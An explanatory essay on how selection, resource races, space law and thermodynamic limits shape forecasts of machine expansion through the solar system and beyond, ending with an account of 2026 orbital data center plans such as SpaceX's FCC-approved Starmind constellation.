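In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used a mathematical model to study how selection would affect colonists at the edge of an expanding civilization. In the model, spacecraft called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. The model assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony acts as it likes, and that nothing travels faster than light. It also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so the first seed to land gets the oasis.

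A colony chooses how long to grow before launching (s), how far its seeds travel (x), how fast they go (v) and how well they withstand the journey. Let R(s) be the resources it can spend on seeds after growing for a time s, C the cost of each seed, and A the number that must set out for one to arrive. The expected number of arrivals is

G = R(s) / (C × A).

Each generation takes a time T = s + x/v, so the frontier advances at an average speed of x/T. Waiting longer gives a colony more resources but delays the advance, while faster or tougher seeds require more resources. Hanson shows that the colonists at the leading edge will be those with the highest x/T that keeps G at 1 or above.

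If each colony launches 1,000 seeds and two survive, the colonists' numbers double every generation. Some of them could then launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still not die out. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until only one seed per colony survives on average, and then a colony at the edge must spend all its resources on seeds to keep its place. If a lineage spent a tenth of its resources on anything else, each colony would have 0.9 successors on average, and after 50 generations the lineage would shrink to half a per cent of its original size. It could make up its numbers by growing for longer before each launch, but then it would fall behind.

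Hanson compares this kind of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who care only about the frontier use whatever supports fast growth and then move on, and those left behind hurry to catch up. Collecting most of a star's light might take too long to interest them. Selection for speed alone could spread machines across the galaxy while leaving most of its sunlight idle, so it supports the forecast that machines will expand to other stars more than the forecast that they will build a Dyson swarm around each one.

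Hanson also finds that if seeds face the same danger over every light-year, colonists at the edge wait to launch until growth at their oasis has started to slow, because a colony that is growing fast enough gains more by waiting than by leaving. If this also applies to the first colonists, competition would keep machines at work in the solar system as long as industry there was growing rapidly. However, the model assumes that technology no longer changes, which would hardly be true of the first colonists.

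Slower colonists with different values could follow the first wave and use what it left behind. Hanson thinks this possibility may be the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave that left at the same time as the first and travelled at 79 per cent of its speed would reach about half the volume. These colonists would have time to build large structures around stars.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) disputes the claim that the colonists would burn up so much. Hanson's colonists cross short distances over many generations, which allows many rounds of selection. Sandberg instead considers probes that cross very long distances in a few generations, and he calculates that powering them would take only a very small part of the resources within their reach. If two groups start from the same place at the same time and can observe each other, the group with more resources wins outright, because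 it can send equally heavy probes to the same targets faster. Selection then ends after one round, and the goals of the group that was richest at the start are the ones that spread.

A civilization can expand quickly without valuing speed for its own sake. Imagine that one civilization wants only to spread and another wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives. The second can send out nearly identical probes, adding an instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim. Each probe already has to carry a huge store of designs and star maps, so the instruction might lengthen that store by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the second civilization would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four days at close to the speed of light. Chance differences between journeys would matter far more. Any handicap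 would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but this race is finite because the expansion of space puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

The trillionth is a guess, and the argument holds only if the probes follow their instruction for billions of years. Error-correcting codes can prevent accidental changes, but they would not stop a probe from deciding to redesign itself. If the argument is right, selection does much less to eliminate goals other than expansion. Expansion also becomes more likely, because a civilization with almost any use for distant resources could compete for them with little sacrifice.

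### The exchange with Bradbury

Robert Bradbury, who had been working out how a civilization could turn a whole solar system into a computer, thought an advanced civilization would want computing power above all. He thought it would gain more by building the best possible computer at home than by colonizing the nearest stars. In a mailing-list reply to Bradbury, *What Do Advanced Aliens Want?*, Hanson (1999) wrote that people value computation mostly as a means to other things. He said he could more easily argue that "natural selection will favor civilizations that try to expand spatially".

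Bradbury answered that the densest local intelligence has the best chance of surviving, provided it can predict and track what happens around it. Because signals take so long to travel between stars, he expected it to solve most problems itself. He admitted that his view of which problems could be divided among distant computers was a gut feeling. In a message that Hanson quoted, Bradbury added that rejecting distant material or information makes sense if getting it takes more resources than making it locally.

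Hanson saw little need for a tradeoff between expansion and density. He argued that if launching a probe takes less than 0.1 per cent of a mature system's resources, and over a billion systems are open to colonists, each system could be as dense as Bradbury wanted, apart from the resources spent on the probe. He asked whether Bradbury would still say that the single original system survives better than a billion slightly smaller ones.

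Hanson has the better argument about the survival of a lineage. If each system had an even chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten survived would be 99.9 per cent. But a war between colonies or a flaw in shared software could destroy many systems at once. Bradbury's computer might also care about its own survival rather than its lineage, and it could reasonably see a billion distant descendants as possible rivals.

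The selection argument doesn't depend on whether such a computer can be persuaded. If some systems stay at home and others spread, the ones that spread will hold nearly everything. But this requires at least one civilization that wants to spread and can. In a later discussion, *Dark matter and ET*, Hanson suggested that a robust way to forecast aliens' goals is to predict that they will diverge widely.

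### What selection needs

Selection would favor expansion only if machines differed in how much they expand, their successors inherited those differences, unclaimed resources were within reach, and nobody could stop the machines that left. A singleton (a single decision-maker with no rivals) would remove the competition, although it might still expand for its own reasons. Several powerful groups could also remove it if they made a binding agreement and could detect anyone who broke it.

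Expansion can continue even if some new colonies don't inherit the goal of expanding. Suppose each expanding colony founds two others. If 40 per cent of new colonies don't expand, each expanding colony has an average of 1.2 successors that do, and the expansion continues. If 60 per cent don't, the average falls to 0.8 and the expansion dies out. Machines could probably pass on their goals more exactly than living things pass on their traits, which would help an expanding lineage. But exact copying also reduces variation. If every machine started with the same cautious goal and copied it faithfully, there would be no differences in goals for selection to act on.

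Moravec and Sandberg disagree about what happens to machines that stay behind. Moravec expects others to consume them. Sandberg assumes that claims are secure, because a defender could destroy its own resources before an invader took them, leaving the invader with a net loss. In that case, machines that are content with what they have can keep it, and machines compete only for the idle resources that remain. If Moravec is right, even a machine with modest goals has to grow, or at least arm itself.

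Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that the mix of behavior among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In biology, genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination. Preventing expansion would require coordinating everyone who could leave, because one defector might be enough to start it. Within the solar system, a coalition that owned most of the industry might still catch a small defector early. Sandberg points out that coordination can't be enforced over large distances, so rules for distant colonies would have to be in place before the colonists left. He considers the stakes very high, since using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30.

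### Could one actor outgrow the rest?

Some people who work on space governance divide the competition into three stages, first for control of the Earth, then of the Sun's energy, and then of the galaxy. In the second stage, an actor starts turning asteroids into solar collectors and uses the power to mine more asteroids. If nobody catches up, it eventually controls most of the Sun's light and can decide who launches anything to the stars. They think the first two stages matter far more than the third.

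MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, include races for resources in space among the challenges advanced AI would bring. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, which would leave institutions little time to react. They want people to start now on designing a legal framework for property claims in space. They think some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before progress speeds up.

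Whether a head start is decisive depends on its length relative to the doubling time. If two actors' industries double at the same rate, a lead of L years with a doubling time of D years makes the leader's industry 2^(L/D) times as large as the follower's. With a lead of one doubling, the leader's industry stays twice as large, and if both grow until the resources run out, the leader ends up with two-thirds of them. With a lead of five doublings, the ratio is 32 to 1 and the leader ends up with 97 per cent. The ratio increases only if the leader's industry doubles faster, for example because a larger industry can do more research.

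There are reasons to doubt that such a lead would open up in space. Rivals would be unlikely to wait through five doublings before starting their own growth. An actor with machines that could copy themselves on an asteroid could also presumably make similar machines for use on Earth, where industry has room for many doublings. If it did get that far ahead, it might already dominate the Earth, and space would then add little to its advantage. Building such an industry in secret would be difficult, because the technology would first need a very large research program. The first collectors would not be secure either, since a rival could put its own closer to the Sun and shade them.

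Sandberg gives an example in which the leader loses. One group has 80 per cent of a solar system's initial resources and sends probes at 83 per cent of the speed of light to a destination 200 light-years away, which they reach after 240 years. The other group can manage only 55 per cent of light speed and would take 361 years if it went directly. Instead it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches much faster probes, which can arrive in as little as 214 years. The plan works only if the group gathers resources for 7 to 40 years. The leader could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars first, so the group with more resources wins the race only if it also avoids major strategic mistakes.

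### What space law allows

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. Article II forbids nations to appropriate outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, "or by any other means". A country therefore can't acquire an asteroid by covering it with machines. The article mentions only national appropriation, but most lawyers think it also rules out private ownership of celestial bodies, since a private title would need a state to recognize it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorize and supervise those activities.

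The treaty also says that everyone is free to explore and use space, but it doesn't specify whether someone who digs up ore owns it. The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets American citizens own, use and sell the space resources they obtain, while disclaiming US sovereignty over the places the resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws that also allow private ownership. Supporters often compare these laws to the rules for fishing on the high seas, where fishers own their catch but not the water.

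The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, also hold that extracting resources does not inherently constitute national appropriation under Article II. They provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations, in which other parties are expected to coordinate with the operator to avoid harmful interference. More than fifty countries have signed, but Russia and China have not. The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, forbids ownership of resources still in place, and promises an international system to govern their extraction. It also covers the other bodies of the solar system. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, including none of the three largest space powers.

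The precedents for owning asteroid material involve tiny amounts. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back about 127 grams between them, and nobody seriously disputed who owned it. The comparison with fishing, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea, suits samples of that size better than it suits a company that turns a whole asteroid into machines. That company would own all the material without ever having claimed the asteroid. A safety zone around a growing factory could also become hard to tell apart from territory.

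Giving ownership to whoever extracts something first also encourages a race. Suppose an asteroid would yield a profit of 100 million dollars, before subtracting what firms spend competing for it, and ten firms have an equal chance of getting there first. Each would be willing to spend up to 10 million dollars trying, so together they could use up the whole profit. A body that auctioned mining rights in advance could avoid this duplication and also set some asteroids aside. No country can hold such an auction alone, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prevents it from owning what it would be selling. States would first have to agree on who had the authority.

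### Enforcing rules on industry that copies itself

States enforce space law mostly through people and property on Earth. They license launches and radio frequencies, and their courts can fine a company or seize its assets. These methods work as long as the owner has something to lose on Earth. They are untested on self-replicating industry because none exists, and Moravec's orphaned research division would have no owner to fine.

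The treaty's wording also fits such an industry badly. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over objects launched into space that appear on its registry, but a factory that machines built from asteroid ore would never have been launched. The article also lets owners keep objects constructed on a celestial body, but it doesn't specify who owns the tenth generation of factories after the original company has dissolved.

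The timing of rules may be a bigger problem than their wording. If an industry doubled every year and governments took five years to settle a dispute about it, it would be 32 times larger by the time they ruled. Governments would have the most influence early on, while the industry still depended on supplies from Earth. An industry that could make 95 per cent of its own mass but imported its computer chips would stop growing if the shipments stopped. Once it could make everything itself, stopping it would require sending machines that could reach and disable it.

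Moravec anticipated this problem in his police clauses. His lawful companies would first refuse to do business with an outlaw, then use force if that failed. A self-sufficient outlaw wouldn't need their business, so they would have to rely on force. They would need enough machines in space to overpower an opponent that might be doubling every year. Governments that wanted to limit industrial growth in space might therefore have to build a large space industry to enforce the limit.

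## How much computing unused sunlight and planets could support

Most writers who forecast industry in space expect machines to use the energy they capture for computing. One reason is that computing helps with many goals, such as planning, designing machines or running minds. Another is that the machines are themselves computers, so more computing power means more machines or faster ones. Computing is also convenient for forecasters because physics sets a minimum energy for some of its steps, which lets them calculate an upper limit on the amount of computing without knowing how the machines work.

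The idea that machines would use a star's light for computing is still an assumption. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, points out that most of the energy that technology uses on Earth goes to things other than computing. A machine could instead use a star's light to send a very strong radio signal or to make antimatter.

Recent growth gives the assumption some support. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a working paper by the astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues, who estimated that computing used energy equal to two ten-millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth. They calculated that if this energy use kept growing exponentially, it would equal all of that sunlight in about a century. This implies growth of about 17 per cent a year, and at that rate computing would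 need the Sun's whole output some 140 years later. One reader of the article compared the forecast to a nineteenth-century economist advising the government to train more blacksmiths because transport would need ever more horseshoes. The comparison is fair because the extrapolation includes no reason for wanting so much computing.

### The matter available

The solar system has far more matter than anyone could use soon, but most of it is hydrogen and helium.

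| Bodies | Mass (kg) | Earth masses | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.0004 | Rock, metal, carbon compounds |
| Moons | 6.4 × 10^23 | 0.11 | Rock and ice |
| Rocky planets | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2 | Iron, oxygen, silicon, magnesium |
| Giant planets | 2.7 × 10^27 | 445 | Hydrogen and helium |
| The Sun | 2.0 × 10^30 | 333,000 | Hydrogen and helium |

Asteroids are the easiest source of material because their gravity is weak, but together they have only about 3 per cent of the Moon's mass. The Earth makes up half the mass of the rocky planets, so machines that left it alone would still have about one Earth mass of rock and metal, most of it in Venus. The giant planets probably contain several tens of Earth masses of heavier elements, deep under their hydrogen.

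The Sun has the solar system's largest supply of elements heavier than helium. They make up only about 1.4 per cent of its mass, but that is still roughly ten times the mass of all the planets. Extracting them would be slow. Lifting a kilogram away from the Sun's surface takes 1.9 × 10^11 joules, so even machines using the Sun's entire output would raise less than one Moon's mass of gas in a year, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium.

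Most of the elements that machines would need in bulk are common, including iron and aluminum for structures, silicon for chips and solar cells, and carbon for very strong materials. Other elements used in electronics are much scarcer. In the most primitive meteorites, which have nearly the same mix of solid elements as the Sun, silicon makes up about a tenth of the mass and gallium about ten parts in a million. Planets have concentrated some scarce elements into ores, but the total amount is still small. An industry using most of the solar system's matter would therefore have to design its machines around the common elements.

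### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. A stored bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one and the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the computer has to release at least that much entropy into its surroundings as heat. At temperature T, the heat is at least

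E = kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At that temperature, the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts could power at most about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

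The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 billion watts. The Sun emits about eight thousand trillion times as much power. If all that electricity had gone into erasing bits at the Landauer limit, it would have been enough for about 1.6 × 10^31 erasures a second.

Real computers do much less computing per joule. Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022 that many AI companies have used, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules, about 240 million times the energy needed to erase one bit at the limit. This is partly because each operation involves thousands of smaller logical steps. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 2021 that artificial computing could become more than ten million times as efficient. They also estimated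 that living things, which process information when they copy their DNA, were about ten times as efficient as computers.

Much of the gap exists because switches must be reliable. If a switch used only kT ln 2 to hold a bit, random heat would flip it about half the time. The chance of an error falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit in place. To have only one error in 10^25 steps, a switch needs an E of about 58 kT, or 83 times the Landauer limit, and ordinary logic turns all of that energy into heat each time it switches. Moving data along wires takes additional energy, often more than the logic itself. Reaching the Landauer limit also requires erasing bits slowly, and faster switching wastes more energy.

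### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit doesn't apply to steps that keep all their information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which input produced it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover the input. A reversible program can calculate an answer, copy it into blank memory and then run backwards, which clears its working memory without erasing any information.

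If a machine erased only one bit for every million operations, the limit would allow a million times as many operations from the same sunlight. But Bradbury (1999) notes in *Reversible computing & MBrains* that reversible computers spend time undoing their calculations and need more circuits to save information that existing designs throw away. Larger circuits also cause longer delays. Wright adds that any computer makes some errors, and correcting an error requires erasing a bit.

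A computer that erases no bits still loses energy to friction, and in many proposed designs the loss per operation is proportional to speed. If one machine has a hundred times as many parts as another and runs each at a tenth of the speed, it does ten times as many operations for the same power. Reversible computing could therefore make matter more valuable relative to sunlight, because a machine with a fixed power supply could keep increasing its output by adding parts and running them all more slowly. Nobody knows how far this could go. Ordinary processors still erase bits at nearly every step, more than 25 years after Bradbury's message.

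Bradbury was replying to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had suggested that the machines that compute should never erase anything. Instead, they would send their unwanted bits to be erased at the edge of the civilization or near black holes, where it is easier to dump heat. Bradbury found the idea very interesting but thought it might be hard to carry out. It also depends on the resources needed to move bits that far.

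### Why radiators matter

A machine in space has to radiate its heat away unless it is willing to throw away material, as Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, explains. An ideal radiator of area A at temperature T gives off

P = AσT⁴,

where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 kelvin, each square meter radiates about 460 watts. At 150 kelvin it radiates only 29.

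Halving a computer's temperature halves the energy needed to erase a bit, so the same power can erase twice as many. But the radiator must be 16 times as large, so each square meter of it supports only an eighth as many erasures. Running colder therefore saves energy but requires more material. The savings end at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of space, because cooling a computer below that would take energy of its own.

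Hein expects advanced radiators to emit about a kilowatt per kilogram. At that rate, getting rid of the Sun's whole output would take 3.8 × 10^23 kilograms of radiators, slightly more than the mass of Mercury. Colder radiators would need more mass for the same power unless engineers made them thinner.

Wright works out how these effects combine for a Dyson sphere, which he treats as a thin shell of satellites that absorb sunlight on one side and radiate heat on the other. If L is the Sun's output, T* the temperature of its surface (5,772 kelvin) and T the temperature of the radiators, the highest possible rate of erasures is

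r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*).

The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries away more entropy than the simple calculation assumes. The last factor is the largest fraction of sunlight that an ideal engine could turn into useful work. At 300 kelvin, the two factors together raise the earlier figure by about a quarter.

Wright's earlier *Dyson Spheres* (2020) says that large spheres can compute more because they get more work from sunlight and each computation requires less work. But the gains diminish quickly. By the 2023 formula, moving a shell from 0.3 to 40 times the Earth's distance from the Sun would multiply its computing by about 13 and its area by about 18,000. Wright concludes that the best use of a limited amount of matter would generally be a very small, hot Dyson sphere.

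### Bradbury's Matrioshka brain

*Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) describes several forms of a solar-system computer. The best-known has several shells, each a swarm of computers, nested around the Sun like Russian dolls. The innermost shell absorbs sunlight, computes with it, and radiates the energy outward as heat. The next shell absorbs this heat and does the same at a lower temperature, and so on. Every shell handles the Sun's full output, because computing turns energy into heat without using it up. Each shell has to be larger than the one inside it, because it radiates the same power at a lower temperature.

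Bradbury would place each layer as close to the Sun as its materials could withstand, to shorten the distance signals travel between computers. His candidate materials include titanium carbide, aluminum oxide, diamond, silicon carbide, gallium arsenide, silicon, organic materials and superconductors. The example below has five shells. Their temperatures and computing come from Wright's equations, and their materials are assigned roughly by the heat they tolerate. One astronomical unit (AU) is the Earth's distance from the Sun.

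| Distance from the Sun | Absorbs | Radiates at | Possible materials | Light crosses it in | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | Sunlight | 1,240 K | Titanium carbide, aluminum oxide | 1.7 minutes | 5% |
| 0.4 AU | Heat at 1,240 K | 620 K | Diamond, silicon carbide | 7 minutes | 6% |
| 1 AU | Heat at 620 K | 390 K | Gallium arsenide, silicon, organics | 17 minutes | 7% |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter's orbit) | Heat at 390 K | 170 K | Silicon | 87 minutes | 24% |
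| 30 AU (Neptune's orbit) | Heat at 170 K | 72 K | Superconductors, data storage | 8.3 hours | 59% |

The outermost shell does most of the computing in this example because erasing a bit takes the least energy there. But it is so large that each square meter of the innermost shell does about 7,000 times as much computing as a square meter of the outermost. If machines melted down all four rocky planets and spread them over the outermost shell, each square meter would weigh about as much as a square meter of kitchen foil. That mass would have to include the computers, radiators and coolant, and Bradbury thought the computers would probably be a very small part of it.

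A post on Wikipedia's *Talk:Matrioshka brain* page, apparently by Bradbury, describes a plan with five to ten layers, from inside Mercury's orbit to beyond Pluto's. It puts most of the computing in the inner layers and most of the data storage in the outer ones. When material is scarce, this division works better than the ideal shares in the table, because the inner layers do much more computing per kilogram.

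Bradbury wanted the last layer to radiate at close to the temperature of space. By the same equations, a shell at 3 kelvin would have a radius of more than a quarter of a light-year. All the planets, including their hydrogen, would supply only about 0.03 grams per square meter of the shell.

Wright finds that nesting shells offers little or no advantage for computing. Each shell's maximum computing rate is proportional to 1/T(out) − 1/T(in), where T(in) is the temperature of the radiation it absorbs and T(out) is the temperature at which it radiates. The intermediate temperatures cancel when you add the shells' rates, so the total depends only on the Sun and the outermost shell. A single shell at Neptune's distance could therefore do as much computing as all five. Real engines would fall short of this ideal, but a single shell using a less efficient type that Wright considers would still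 reach about nine-tenths of it.

Bradbury's other reasons for nesting still apply despite this result. The inner shells would be much better for work that needs quick communication, and no single material is best at every temperature. Builders could also start with a small shell near the Sun and use it while they gathered material for larger ones. But the result weakens the case for taking the outer planets apart to build cold shells, since one shell at the Earth's distance would provide about 17 per cent of the computing with a nine-hundredth of the outermost shell's area.

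### What a slow computer can do

A signal takes about 1,000 seconds to cross a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A processor running at three billion steps a second would complete three trillion steps in that time. A more compact computer would shorten the delay but concentrate the heat. Bradbury quotes Drexler's finding that fast nanomechanical logic would give off about 10^12 watts per cubic meter, more than any cooling system could remove. Bradbury estimates that a planet-sized computer would spend over 99.999 per cent of its power pumping coolant.

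Whether the delay matters depends on how often the parts need to communicate. Suppose a job requires W steps of work, N is the number of steps the whole machine can do each second, and the parts have to exchange results m times with a delay of d seconds each time. The job takes about

W/N + m × d

seconds. With a delay of 1,000 seconds, ten exchanges add less than three hours and a million add 32 years. More processors reduce only the first term.

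Searching for a secret key or testing a large number of molecules requires very little communication between processors, because each can work on its own candidates. So does running many separate minds, if each fits inside one satellite. Simulations of physical systems can also work well, since each region mainly affects its neighbors and neighboring satellites can simulate neighboring regions. Storage can tolerate long delays if nobody needs the data quickly.

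Training one large neural network across satellites would work badly with current methods, because the processors combine their results many thousands of times. A reader of Centauri Dreams suggested that training might be acceptable as a slow batch job. That would require each satellite or group of satellites to train mostly on its own and combine its results with the others only occasionally.

A single mind that had to bring all its thoughts together would be very slow. It could instead work like a large organization, with local parts making most decisions and sending a few questions to the whole. Bradbury thought the best design depended on the problem, and that communication might matter more than raw computing, as it seems to in the human brain. He suggested that a group of small, cold superconducting bodies might suit some problems better, despite having much less processing power. He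 also considered brains run on power beamed from elsewhere, which could pack their computers closer together because they would have no star in the middle.

How much a machine would gain from more sunlight depends on how well its work tolerates communication delays. It would get nearly the full benefit of every new satellite if it wanted to run many separate minds or experiments, but satellites on the far side of the Sun would do very little to speed up a single line of thought.

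### Pricing unused starlight in lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) treats unused starlight as a loss of possible lives. He takes an estimate from Bradbury that one star could power 10^42 operations a second and assumes that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. One star could then support 10^25 minds at a time. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars, so it could support 10^38 minds. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in colonizing the supercluster loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 a second.

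A rate of 10^42 operations per second is well below the Landauer limit, since it allows each operation about 130,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 300 kelvin. Dividing the Sun's output among 10^25 minds gives each about 38 watts, more than the 25 watts that Hein gives for a human brain. Bostrom's calculation therefore requires computers that run minds about as efficiently as brains do.

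Hein uses a much higher estimate of the computing a mind needs, 10^20 operations a second, and calculates that simulating one mind would take between a million and a hundred billion watts, depending on how far computers improve. The Sun could then support between 4 × 10^15 and 4 × 10^20 simulated minds. Even the higher number is about 26,000 times smaller than Bostrom's.

Bostrom also gives an estimate for people who doubt that simulated minds would count. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the loss across the whole supercluster would be more than 10^13 possible lives a second. For the Sun alone, the loss is about three lives a second, compared with about 3 × 10^15 if the lives are simulated. Nearly all of the estimated loss from the Sun's unused light therefore depends on whether a computer can have experiences that matter morally.

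Counting uncreated lives as a loss also requires several moral premises. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living and that creating more of them makes the world better. He also assumes that each person's welfare counts fully however many other people exist, and that it counts the same whenever it occurs. People who think we should make existing lives go well, but have no reason to create new ones, can deny that this is a loss without disputing the physics. The chance to create such lives would give a machine a reason to expand only if its goals gave weight to them.

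Bostrom thinks these premises can be relaxed. He says the conclusion still holds if only a significant part of what is good adds up in this way, and if the future is discounted somewhat. But the discount rate would have to be very small or shrink over time. At a constant 1 per cent a year, a life 10,000 years from now would count for about 2 × 10^-44 of a life today, so even 10^38 such lives would count for far less than one present life. Lives around most of the supercluster's stars would count for even less, because those stars are millions of light-years away.

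Bostrom concludes that preventing events that would wipe out humanity or permanently limit its future matters more than expanding quickly. Such an event could lose everything. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of what they could support. A century of delay loses about a fifty-millionth of the light the Sun has left to emit in its main stage of life. Bostrom calculates that lowering the risk of such an event by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers often use his phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from failed or flawed expansion and seldom for the loss from delay, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes.

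Speed matters more on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view, which gives weight mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, possible people who never come to exist lose nothing, so unused starlight would be no great loss if nobody alive today could benefit from distant stars. But Bostrom thinks there may be at least a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will survive long enough, through medical advances or other new technology, to live for perhaps billions of subjective years. Someone who accepts this would have to weigh the danger of moving too fast against the number of people who would die of old age during the wait.

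## Whether computing in orbit pays: the plans of 2025 and 2026

Several companies plan to put AI computers in orbit and run them on sunlight. Their plans are a small test of the forecast's third premise, that unused resources in space become cheap to reach. Panels in the right orbit can collect sunlight almost without interruption. But the plans are profitable only if the computing is worth more than the satellites, launches and replacements cost.

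SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has the largest plan. On January 30, 2026, it applied to the FCC to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. Three days later it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in an all-stock deal described in SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* (2026). The deal valued the combined company at 1.25 trillion dollars. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Files Federal Request To Launch 1 Million AI Data Center Satellites* suggests that the satellite plan may exist just to justify that figure, though outsiders can't check the motive. The merger also makes it harder to judge whether computing in orbit pays, because SpaceX now owns a large user of computing and can be its own first customer, and orders from xAI would not show that computing in orbit is cheaper.

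### The license

The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on November 25, 2026. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) describes the deadlines in the FCC's order. A satellite counts toward them only once it is operating in its assigned orbit.

| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites operating | Average added per year since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
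| 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |

SpaceX's Starlink network, the largest in orbit, had just over 11,000 satellites when the FCC made its decision, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX would lose the authorization if it missed the deadlines.

The schedule is still lenient. The FCC's ordinary rules give an operator six years to deploy half its satellites and nine years to deploy them all. SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* (2026) asked to be exempt from any deadline, on the grounds that the satellites would use radio only as a backup and so wouldn't keep other operators out of the band. The FCC kept the deadlines but moved them later. Under the ordinary rules, half a million satellites would have been due in 2032, a year before Starmind needs its first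 satellite. Engadget's *SpaceX gets FCC approval to deploy 1 million satellites* notes that Musk has said launches will start in 2027.

The approval is also narrower than the figure of a million satellites suggests. SpaceX proposed six altitude bands, and the FCC accepted its debris plan only for the two below 600 kilometers. The company must first file a final plan for the other four, which start at 686 kilometers or higher. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a March reply to critics, gives a sample layout of 998,240 satellites, all above 686 kilometers. Unless the layout has changed a great deal, most of Starmind needs another approval.

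The FCC was deciding about radio links and debris, and the license does not depend on whether the satellites make money. As GeekRadar points out, we can learn little from the radio terms about how much computing a customer could buy or at what price.

### What has flown

Other companies have filed similar plans. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, lists applications from Starcloud for 88,000 satellites, Blue Origin for up to 51,600 and Cowboy Space for 20,000. It finds little technical detail in any of them.

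The hardware in orbit is tiny by comparison. Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. China launched a satellite called Supercomputing-1 in September 2026, and Google launched a test craft in October with four of its own AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. These flights can show that AI chips work in orbit, but they are much too small to show what a data center there would cost.

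Google's craft belongs to Project Suncatcher, which the company announced in November 2025. Its researchers described a cluster of 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of a central point, each 100 to 200 meters from its neighbors, with lasers carrying data between them. Light crosses the cluster in about seven millionths of a second, which avoids the long communication delays that would slow a computer spread around the Sun. The satellites could therefore train one model together if the lasers carried enough data. Google has demonstrated a fast laser link in a laboratory, but nobody has flown 81 satellites that close together.

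### Power and heat

Reports give different power figures for SpaceX's satellites, partly because they refer to different designs. In March 2026 the company announced the "AI Sat Mini", with 100 kilowatts for its processors. In June it showed AI1, which carries a 120-kilowatt computing payload. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives up to 250 kilowatts for AI1, but that is its peak electrical power. The figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne comes from a scenario in the company's application and does not describe a particular satellite.

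A million satellites at 120 kilowatts each would supply 120 billion watts for computing, about two and a half times the average power that all data centers used in 2024.

Nearly all of this power turns into heat. The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that the plan is "not going to happen", and Engadget reports that he cited basic physical limits on radiating the heat away. The limits are real, and for AI1 they are easy to work out. A flat radiator that emits from both faces gives off

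P = 2εAσT⁴,

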